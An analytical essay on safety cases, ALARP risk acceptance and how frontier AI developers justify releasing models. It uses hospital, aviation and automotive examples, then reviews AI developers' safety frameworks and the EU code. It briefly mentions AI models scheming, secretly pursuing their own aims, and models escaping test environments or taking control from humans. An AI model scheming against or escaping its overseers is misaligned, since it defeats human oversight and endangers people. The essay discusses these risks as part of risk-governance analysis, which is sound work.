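Like HSE, ONR ignores whether a company can afford a precaution, and it holds all nuclear operators to the same standard whatever their size. It makes a small allowance for practical limits, because setting priorities and having the means to do the work can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. An operator with only one qualified welding team might therefore repair the most dangerous pipe first, but a shortage of cash would not justify leaving the others unrepaired.

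Mougan and colleagues, by contrast, would weigh the burden of an evaluation relative to the company's size and capacity. They would also consider how the company plans to release the model and how far the company's own choices caused its constraints. The European Commission's code similarly lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their risk reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints".

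Some of this difference is reasonable. ONR's rule is about precautions that protect people, and a shorter report does not in itself put anyone in danger. But developers use evaluations to find out which precautions a model needs. Suppose a small company and a large one have models that are equally good at hacking, and a realistic test costs €500,000. That might be a tenth of the small company's yearly budget but trivial for the large one. If the regulator excused the small company from the test, its model could reach the public with weaker safeguards, and criminals who used it to attack a hospital would do just as much harm as if they had used the large company's model.

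The regulator can consider the number of users directly when it estimates a model's risk. A small company may have fewer users, which could make its model less dangerous, but company size is a poor substitute for the number of users because millions of people can download a model that a small company has made freely available.

The question has mattered little so far because few small companies build the most advanced models. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to limit the rules to the most capable models.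 That would be a better way to spare small companies than accepting weaker tests from them, because the rules would apply based on what a model can do rather than who made it.

It seems reasonable to allow a company with limited capacity a shorter report, more time or outside help, as long as this doesn't mean accepting less confidence that its model is safe. The code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support with monitoring their models after release. A company that cannot afford a necessary test can delay the release, or offer the model only to vetted customers if the evidence is good enough for that narrower use.

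## Recording the trade-off so that others can contest it

Once a duty holder has enough evidence to decide, it has to record how it weighed the risks against the benefits. People who disagree can then see whether they dispute a measurement, a value judgement or a step in the reasoning. If they see only the decision, they have to accept or oppose it as a whole.

SCSC proposes a record with six parts. The duty holder defines the risk, explains why reducing it further is not practicable, describes the expected benefits, argues that they justify the risk, sets out how it will monitor the risk, and recommends acceptance or rejection. SCSC expects a team to write this argument as one of the last parts of an assurance case before a system goes into use. By then the organisation has usually paid for the system and wants to use it, so it makes sense to draft the argument, or at least the list of alternatives,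 before buying anything.

### A record for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Suppose a hospital wants software that monitors patients' temperature, pulse and blood results and alerts a nurse when they suggest sepsis. The wards have 300 cases a year, and staff currently miss 100 of them, meaning that they recognise the illness too late. (All the figures are invented.) A short record could look like this:

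1. **Risk.** The hospital expects 900 false alarms a year. After about 300 of them, a nurse will start antibiotics that the patient does not need, and about 1 in 100 of those patients will have a serious drug reaction, which makes 3 a year. The prescribing system already checks for known allergies. The supplier has promised an update within 12 months that should halve the false alarms, but it missed its last two deadlines, so the hospital treats the risk as permanent.
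2. **Further reduction.** The hospital considered a higher alert threshold, a doctor's examination before any antibiotics, and extra nurse checks instead of software. It rejected all three for the reasons in the table below.
3. **Benefits.** Staff should miss 60 cases a year instead of 100. Past records suggest that one missed patient in ten dies who would have survived with earlier treatment, so the alert should avert about 4 deaths a year.
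4. **Balance.** The hospital counts a serious reaction as a tenth as bad as a death, because most patients recover fully. The 3 reactions therefore count as 0.3 deaths, against 4 averted. This assumes that nurses will keep answering alerts, and that the 300 hours a year they spend on false alarms will not harm other patients. There is evidence against the first assumption. In a three-month trial, the share of alerts that nurses answered within half an hour fell from 95 to 80 percent.
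5. **Monitoring.** The hospital will reopen the decision if nurses answer fewer than 70 percent of alerts in any month, if the alert finds fewer than 5 otherwise missed cases in a quarter, or if nurses start antibiotics after more than 100 false alarms in a quarter. It will also do so after 4 serious reactions in six months, any death from a reaction, or any change to the software.
6. **Conclusion.** The board should accept the risk on adult wards for 12 months. After that, the alert goes off unless the board renews its approval. The decision does not cover children, because the trial did not include them.

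| Option | Deaths averted per year | False alarms per year | Serious reactions per year | Hospital's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert as proposed | 4 | 900 | 3 | Chosen |
| Higher alert threshold | 2.5 | 300 | 1 | Averts 1.5 fewer deaths to avoid 2 reactions |
| Doctor's examination before antibiotics | 3 | 900 | 1 | The delay would come too late for 10 patients |
| Extra nurse checks instead of software | 2 | 200 | Fewer than 1 | Averts half as many deaths and costs £500,000 more |

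SCSC's six parts do not include a step for identifying who benefits and who bears the risk, which the PRAISE template would require. The omission matters here because the patients who react to unnecessary antibiotics never had sepsis, so they bear a risk for the benefit of other patients. Most people might accept this on admission, when they don't know which group they will be in. But if, for example, patients with arthritis set off a large share of the false alarms, the hospital would have to justify the risk to them separately.

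The triggers rely mainly on frequent events because the important ones are rare. If the true rate of serious reactions doubled to 6 a year, the hospital would have only about a 35 percent chance of seeing 4 or more in any six months. A doubling in unnecessary antibiotics would almost certainly show up within a quarter. The hospital could not confirm the 4 averted deaths by counting deaths, because the count would ordinarily vary by more than 4 from year to year.

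The hospital also needs to reopen the decision when something other than its own results changes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid) lists new regulations, new safety evidence and design changes as reasons to reassess a safety case. AI makes design changes harder to notice. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without warning. The hospital's trigger for software changes will work only if the supplier is required to announce them.

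### Finding the premise that matters

A critic can contest a recorded decision if they can find the premise they dispute and see how much it would have to change to alter the result. The hospital can help by calculating the break-even point for each important premise.

| Premise | Hospital's figure | Having no alert would be better if | A doctor's examination first would be better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
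| Share of missed patients who die for lack of earlier treatment | 10 percent | Below 0.75 percent | Below 2 percent |
| How bad a serious reaction is, compared with a death | 0.1 | Above 1.33 | Above 0.5 |
| Patients for whom waiting for a doctor would take too long | 10 a year | Does not matter | Fewer than 2 a year |

The alert is clearly better than no alert, even for someone who thinks a serious drug reaction is as bad as a death. The comparison with a doctor's examination is much closer and depends on the claim that the examination would come too late for 10 patients. If the hospital could get a doctor to the bedside quickly enough that it came too late for only one patient, the examination would avert 3.9 deaths with 1 reaction and would be the better choice. A critic should therefore ask where the figure of 10 came from, which nobody would have known to do if the hospital had compared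 the alert only with doing nothing.

The table also shows which disagreements do not need to be settled. A patient whose kidneys never recovered from a drug reaction might think 0.1 is far too low and 0.3 is closer. The hospital does not have to resolve this, because either figure leads to the same decision.

None of this helps a critic who cannot see the record or the evidence behind it. Lack of access also limits outside reviews of AI developers. SCSC includes members of the public among the people who may need to see an assurance case. The hospital should also name someone who must answer objections, because otherwise it could publish everything and still ignore a good objection.

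### Claims and challenges in a diagram

In a long written argument, it can be hard to see which claims depend on which evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed, presents the argument as a diagram. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, the diagram shows each element of a safety argument and how the elements relate.

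| Element | Symbol | Example from the sepsis record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, meaning a claim | Rectangle | The alert is acceptably safe on adult wards |
| Strategy, meaning how smaller claims support a larger one | Parallelogram | Compare the benefits and harms of each option |
| Solution, meaning evidence | Circle | Results of the three-month trial |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded sides | The adult wards and the current version of the software |
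| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nurses will keep answering alerts |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a reaction counts as a tenth of a death |
| Challenge | Dashed line with an open arrowhead | Links a critic's objection to the assumption about nurses |
| Defeated element | Cross over the symbol | Shows that an assumption, claim or challenge has failed |

Goal Structuring Notation had no standard symbols for challenges until its third version. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the addition of these symbols to the criticism of bias in safety cases that followed the Nimrod crash.

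The hospital's diagram would have the main claim at the top, with arrows leading down to smaller claims and then to evidence. A critic could add the claim that nurses will increasingly ignore alerts, support it with the trial results, and draw a dashed line from it to the hospital's assumption. If the hospital had no answer, it would cross out the assumption. Anyone could then follow the arrows back up and see that the claim of 4 averted deaths had lost part of its support. If a change in the rota brought the response rate back to 95 percent, the hospital could cross out the challenge instead.

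A critic can challenge an argument in three ways, and each needs a different answer. Rebutting it means offering evidence for the opposite conclusion, for example that sepsis deaths did not fall at another hospital that installed the same software. Undercutting it means questioning the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, accurate results from a summer trial with every ward fully staffed could still be a poor guide to January. Undermining it means questioning the evidence itself, for example because the supplier's employees decided which alarms counted as false.

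Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants safety case authors to look for challenges every time they add a layer to the argument, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. He demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The authors first list three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. They then find from experience with earlier pumps that some patients are allergic to the materials, so they add this hazard and a new claim that they will have to support.

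Another challenge is that a patient might modify the pump, which would then no longer match the design in the safety case. In Hawkins's example, the developers answer with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. A similar example from SCSC relies on trustworthy patients, a lack of reports of tampering and the pump's built-in checks. Tests are better evidence than a lack of reports, which may only mean that nobody looked. Some people with diabetes have modified pumps to let home-made software control the dose, so a manufacturer that dismissed this challenge years ago might have to reopen it.

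Hawkins would keep answered challenges on record but hide them from the main diagram so readers can follow the core argument. That seems sensible, as long as unanswered challenges stay visible.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) criticises the notation for not defining "assumption" and "context" precisely, so two readers could approve the same diagram while understanding it differently. It also compares the notation with Claims-Argument-Evidence, a similar one that puts more emphasis on written justification. For a trade-off, the writing is usually more important than the diagram, because an oval marked J shows where the hospital made a value judgement, but a patient who wants to dispute that judgement needs to read the reasons for it.

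### A conclusion assumed from the start

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in its lower fuselage. The fire killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's manufacturers had completed its safety case the year before. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official review's findings that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers".

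Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, described the failures in a speech to nuclear engineers. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40 percent of the risks in the safety case were still open or inadequately controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

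The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because a fleet with a 3 percent chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault has a 40 percent chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrods were also getting older and flying more, and they had a history of fuel leaks.

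One sign of this problem is a conclusion that the system is safe, followed by a list of open risks. Another is the absence of any counter-evidence, since almost every real system has some. A reviewer can also ask the people who operate the system whether they recognise the description of it, and ask the authors what finding would have made them recommend rejection. If the authors cannot name one, they probably chose their conclusion before weighing the evidence.

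Haddon-Cave recommended the name "risk case" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. SCSC similarly says that a safety case is still successful if it shows that a system is not yet safe. In the sepsis example, a recommendation to reject the alert would have been just as useful to the board.

Checking that a company followed the right procedure would not have exposed the Nimrod's problems. Haddon-Cave notes that witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had complained of auditors who followed paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. He also warns that complexity gives false comfort, and has seen GSN diagrams several yards long. A reviewer impressed by a diagram's complexity may not notice that its most important claim is unsupported.

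### What the Ford Pinto memo covered

The Ford Pinto memo is probably the best-known example of a company using a price on lives to refuse a cheap repair, although it was about a different repair from the one most people associate with it. Ford introduced the Pinto, a small car, in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle and could rupture when another car hit the Pinto from behind. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones published a cost-benefit calculation from the 1973 memo, and many readers took it as Ford's reason for not fixing the tank.

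Ford employees Grush and Saunby wrote the memo about a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks after cars roll over, and Ford sent it to NHTSA to argue against the rule. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, roughly a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States.

| Harm prevented | Number | Value of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
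| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The $200,000 came from NHTSA, which had based it largely on lost earnings. The cost is about 2.8 times the benefit, so a company applying a disproportion factor of 1 could reject the change, but one applying a factor of 3 would have to make it. The benefit would also exceed the cost if each death were valued at more than about $690,000. Because the memo lists its numbers, a critic can easily see which ones to dispute.

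The memo dates from more than two years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot show how Ford designed the car. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981), however, a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over a fatal Pinto fire. The court found evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and could have corrected the design at little cost, with one set of improvements costing $15.30 per car. It also found evidence that Ford put off the correction after weighing lives against profits.

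A reviewer who finds a price on lives in a safety case should first check which product, accident and decision the calculation covers, then whether the cost looks large only because someone multiplied it by the size of the fleet. Ford's total of $137.5 million to prevent 180 deaths, for example, comes to $11 for each buyer. Multiplying is legitimate if the analyst also counts the harm across the whole fleet, as Grush and Saunby did. Comparing the cost for a whole fleet with only the few injuries that victims had already reported would be misleading.

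### Inflated benefits and missing options

The easiest way to inflate a benefit is to count everything a system does instead of the difference it makes. Suppose the sepsis software correctly flags 200 cases a year, but staff are already treating 160 of those patients when the alert sounds. A supplier who counted all 200 could claim 20 averted deaths instead of 4. A reviewer should ask what would have happened to the same patients without the system, and whether anybody has checked. Another warning sign is a benefit figure taken from a supplier's brochure alongside a harm figure measured on the hospital's own wards.

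An option that nobody listed is harder to notice. The hospital's table compares four ways of finding sepsis, but each treats every adult ward the same. Suppose four wards account for 30 of the 40 extra cases and only 300 of the false alarms. On the remaining wards, the alert would find 10 extra cases and raise 600 false alarms, averting 1 death and causing 2 serious reactions. The board might still want the alert there, but it should decide that separately. If every alternative on a list is obviously worse than the favourite, that is a reason to ask nurses and engineers what else they would have tried.

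A safety case may also leave out a change planned for later. If the hospital expects to cut its existing nurse checks once the alert is running, it should include the loss of those checks in the comparison. Otherwise it would be using reverse ALARP without admitting it.

Haddon-Cave recommends an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York that describes a related trap, the "apologetic safety case". Its authors know that part of the system does not work as intended and, because a redesign would be too expensive or embarrassing, explain why this is acceptable. The explanation may be correct, but a reviewer cannot tell unless the redesign appears among the options with an estimated cost.

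### Temporary risks that never end

People reasonably accept a larger risk for a month than for ten years, so an organisation that wants to go ahead has an incentive to call a risk temporary. The Nimrod's risks were supposed to end with its retirement, but the Ministry of Defence kept postponing the date, and maintenance problems increased as the aircraft aged.

SCSC asks authors to state how long a temporary risk should last, what will end it, and how confident they are in the date. Suppose the hospital had accepted 3 serious reactions over one year of use because the supplier's update was due. If the update slipped four times, by a year each time, about 15 patients would have had serious reactions over five years, a total the board would never have approved. Each extension would look small compared with switching off a system that staff had come to rely on.

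A reviewer can ask who is responsible for ending the risk, whether that person has the money to do it, and how often the end date has already moved. Someone proposing an extension should have to add up the harm since the original decision as well as the harm expected in the next year. Making approval lapse automatically, as in the hospital's record, also helps because the people who want to continue have to argue for it again.

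### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of safety cases. She published *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* in 2011, after advising the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people at the time thought safety cases would solve the American offshore industry's problems. Leveson (2014) explains in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, that she studied the subject and came to oppose a US safety case regime.

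Leveson's main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson thinks most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect for this reason. She wants certification to focus on trying to show that the system is unsafe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related problem, a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and do little to make them true.

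Defenders accept much of this. Hawkins agrees that confirmation bias is a real weakness, that authors often start after the design is finished, and that some only want to produce a document. He thinks a better process would solve these problems without new notations. SCSC worries that trying only to show that a system is unsafe would introduce the opposite bias, and recommends arguing both sides. Haddon-Cave, whose review Leveson's supporters often cite, still calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. Hawkins quotes his finding that XV230 would not have been lost if the people preparing its safety case had used proper skill and care.

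That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because if defenders blame every failure on a badly written safety case, no accident can count against the method. Regulators also have to deal with authors who are less skilled or less honest, so a method that works only with unusually skilled and honest authors may be a poor choice for them.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced. He also has a stake in the question because he helped develop the regime at HSE. His stronger argument is that it is just as hard to prove that following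 prescriptive rules makes a system safe.

The evidence in favour is thin too. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety case regulations improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The review found mixed opinions about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. However, the review looked at perceived benefits, and a company that has spent a lot of money on a safety case may want to believe it helped.

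*Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) repeats a more concrete estimate from the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. It estimated that the North Sea had fewer accidents than past experience suggested, and that this reduction saved more than twice what the change to safety cases cost. The comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of better equipment and the other reforms that followed Piper Alpha.

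Liberati et al. (2023) conclude that safety cases may have some potential in healthcare but might need changes, particularly if regulators are to use them.

Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce major accidents. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years, and safety cases halve that rate. By a rough calculation, researchers would need more than 200 years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

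Experiments could give a partial answer much sooner. Researchers could plant known faults in a design, give it to several teams, and compare how many faults they find when they use an ordinary safety case, a safety case that requires them to record challenges, or a checklist. This would test whether the method helps people notice dangers, but not whether their organisations then act on them. Failure to act was also a problem with the Nimrod, where many of the listed risks were still open.

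## How developers of frontier AI justify going ahead

Frontier AI developers have adopted safety cases without waiting for proof that they prevent accidents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. These frameworks describe which model abilities would concern the developer and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in November 2026 that it had also introduced safety cases.

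A developer has to justify going ahead at several stages, because an argument that covers one stage may not cover the next. A model in training may escape from its test environment. Once staff use it for their own work, it can reach the company's code and internal messages. After release, criminals can also use it.

### What the frameworks require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it could create entirely new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not release a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and it applies the same test to a Critical model during development.

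"Minimized" suggests reducing a risk as far as possible, as under ALARP, while "sufficiently" suggests a limit that the risk must not exceed. A developer could meet the first condition and fail the second. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reduced scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But if a model schemed in 0.5 percent of a million similar tasks a day, it would still do so 5,000 times a day. Somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and the framework gives no figure for deciding. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

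The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from early 2026, relies less on fixed rules. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence, its precautions and its assessment of the overall risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi writes that the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

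| Developer and framework | Threshold | Basis for going ahead | Competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | Capability thresholds | A risk report arguing that the overall risk is low enough | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its proposals for the whole industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | High and Critical | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
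| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Critical capability levels | A safety case that the company's own governance body finds adequate | Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

None of the three sets a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. They also say little about weighing a particular model's benefits against its risks. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on benefits, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these are the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Such benefits would count in favour of every model Anthropic builds, so they are little help in deciding whether to release a particular model now or in three months, after more work on its safeguards.

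### A capability threshold is not a level of risk

The risk from a model depends on its ability to do harm, who can use it, how well its safeguards work and what defences the victims have. The table compares two hypothetical models that could help criminals attack a power grid.

| | Model A, above the threshold | Model B, below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals with access per year | 10 | 10,000 |
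| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | Certain, because there are none |
| Chance that each then succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Model A is a hundred times as useful as model B to each criminal who gets past its safeguards, but model B causes a thousand times as many attacks. A framework that required stronger safeguards only above the threshold would not require them for model B, even though it is the more dangerous model.

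A real assessment shows the same gap between capability and risk. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claims about models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. A developer still has to explain why the risk is acceptable whether or not its models have crossed a threshold, and it can't use staying below the threshold as the explanation.

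Developers also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons that have changed since the previous report in February. There can be good reasons for such changes, but they make successive reports harder to compare. Readers can follow the changes more easily if the developer also assesses the new model against the old threshold.

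A threshold also covers only the dangers someone thought to include. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also describe the usual order in risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning the assessment, then analyses the risks and compares the results with those criteria. Setting a capability threshold in advance follows part of this order but leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided later.

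### When every developer cites the others

A single company can reasonably consider marginal risk, the risk that its model adds. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding a new one from the public protects few people and denies everyone else its benefits.

Under a test of marginal risk, each new model may make things slightly worse, and the increase becomes part of the baseline for the next model. These increases can add up when many companies apply the test in turn. Suppose criminals have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of using AI to cause a major disaster, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the existing risk, but the chance reaches 2.6 in 1,000 after ten releases and almost 10 in 1,000 after 24. GAMAB, the railway rule, would have stopped this at the first release,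 because it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the old one.

Developers can also cite models that are not yet available. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own adds no risk because the other will be available anyway. Each may be right about its rival, so a regulator who looked only at marginal risk would approve both models, even though neither would be available if both companies held back.

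OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about competitors. Before relaxing its requirements, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than its rival's. A company could keep that last promise while lowering its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's. The check on overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed date instead of from the day after the rival's release.

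Anthropic's policy calls for its risk reports to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small. This is better than reporting only marginal risk, because readers can see the total risk rising. It still doesn't determine how high the total must be before a company should stop, or which company should stop first.

### Can ALARP handle a tiny chance of unlimited harm?

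Some developers and researchers think a future AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of such an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. The usual formula for risk multiplies severity by probability, so if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, the risk would be infinite too. A chance of 1 in a billion would look as bad as 1 in 10, and no ordinary benefit could outweigh either.

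They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could release the system with some risk remaining once the cost of reducing that risk further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

But ALARP does not remove the infinity, because it also uses the severity of the harm when it compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents. If the harm is infinite, reducing its likelihood by any amount has infinite value, so the developer could never refuse a precaution. Read literally, the rule would also require the developer to cancel the model, if cancelling counts as a precaution.

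One response is to treat the harm as enormous but finite. At the pipeline operators' figure of £2.5 million per death, eight billion deaths come to £20,000 trillion, not counting future generations. The table shows what a developer might then have to spend on a precaution.

| Reduction in the chance of human extinction | Value of the precaution | Spending limit with a disproportion factor of 10 |
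| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | £20 billion | £200 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £20,000 | £200,000 |

The calculation now gives answers, but they depend on distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance. Even risk estimates for chemical plants can be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. A developer could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable probability, which would be very hard to refute.

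HSE's upper limits still apply under ALARP, but they were not meant for extinction. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody would only just reach HSE's limit for an individual member of the public, although the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. It would also pass a literal reading of HSE's criterion for accidents killing 50 or more people, which allows a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Somebody would have to set a far lower limit for AI before ALARP could be applied in the usual way. Feakins and colleagues recognise that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but do not propose a figure.

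ALARP is more useful for choosing between precautions. Suppose cutting a training system off from the internet would halve the chance of a catastrophe, while an extra review would reduce it by a tenth, and each costs £20 million. Cutting the connection would reduce the risk five times as much for the same money, whatever the original chance and severity of the catastrophe, because both cancel out of the comparison. ALARP would also put the burden of proof on the developer. These are good reasons to use ALARP for frontier AI, but they don't show that the remaining risk is worth taking.

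Developers can also use an infinite expected loss to argue for going ahead. A company might say that delaying its model has a tiny chance of causing extinction, because a careless rival could get ahead or because the model might have helped to stop a deadly pandemic. The expected losses from going ahead and from delaying are then both infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer. It seems better to argue about specific routes to disaster. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which doubts predictions of AI apocalypse but accepts that the technology brings real dangers, recommends examining those routes and the assumptions behind precise-looking probabilities. It predicts that new risks will usually resemble old ones. That may hold for cyberattacks, but it is a less safe assumption about systems that could become more capable than the people supervising them.

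### Why developers want room for judgement

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy record, complained in 2026 that the third version of its scaling policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the industry. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier, which gives him a reason not to promise to stop alone.

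Amodei's best example of flexible judgement in favour of safety is Mythos, a class of Claude models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for defensive work, until it made them generally available in June. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available, and that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead. He also says Anthropic accepts false alarms from its filters against biological weapons, even though they annoy legitimate biologists and rivals use them to promote their own products. These are real sacrifices, but Amodei chose the examples himself, and they do not show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to give up its place at the frontier.

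The weakness of the argument for staying at the frontier is that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. It applies whether a model's risk is small or large, and it becomes more persuasive as rivals become more reckless. A developer who relies on it should be able to describe a level of risk at which staying at the frontier would no longer be worth it.

Another reason for flexibility is that developers write rules for models that do not exist yet. A test can become too easy within months, as CyberGym did, and a company that had promised to follow its results would have to keep following a poor measure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

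That is a reason to update a criterion, but not to choose one after seeing the results, as the town could have done with its driverless shuttle. A company could keep most of its flexibility by fixing the criteria before it tests each model, publishing its reasons for any change, and applying any looser criterion only to the next model.

Competition affects how much these voluntary rules can achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some releases or offered models to selected partners first, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that "neither is stopping". The leading companies prefer to talk about "pacing". OpenAI has also promised to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop. If a company declines to slow or stop only because it would lose to less careful rivals, it should welcome a rule that binds them all.

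### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's code of practice requires developers who sign it to decide in advance what risk they will accept. For each systemic risk, they define "risk tiers" based mainly on what the model can do, though they may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers may use other criteria only for risks that do not suit tiers, and not for the four risks that the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

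The developer then has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and why this method ensures that they are. It also adds a safety margin. Suppose a dangerous tier begins where a model succeeds in 50 percent of realistic hacking tasks, and a new model succeeds in 42 percent. If better tools could plausibly add 10 points after release, the model might reach 52 percent, so the developer should treat it as already in that tier.

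A developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also report its reasons for going ahead and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The code's tiers could easily repeat the mistake of treating a capability as a risk. To prevent this, the code requires developers to justify the tiers by connecting test scores to an acceptable level of risk, but it does not set that level. Two signatories could therefore accept very different chances of the same disaster, as long as each justified its choice to the AI Office. Article 9 of the AI Act does not set a level either.

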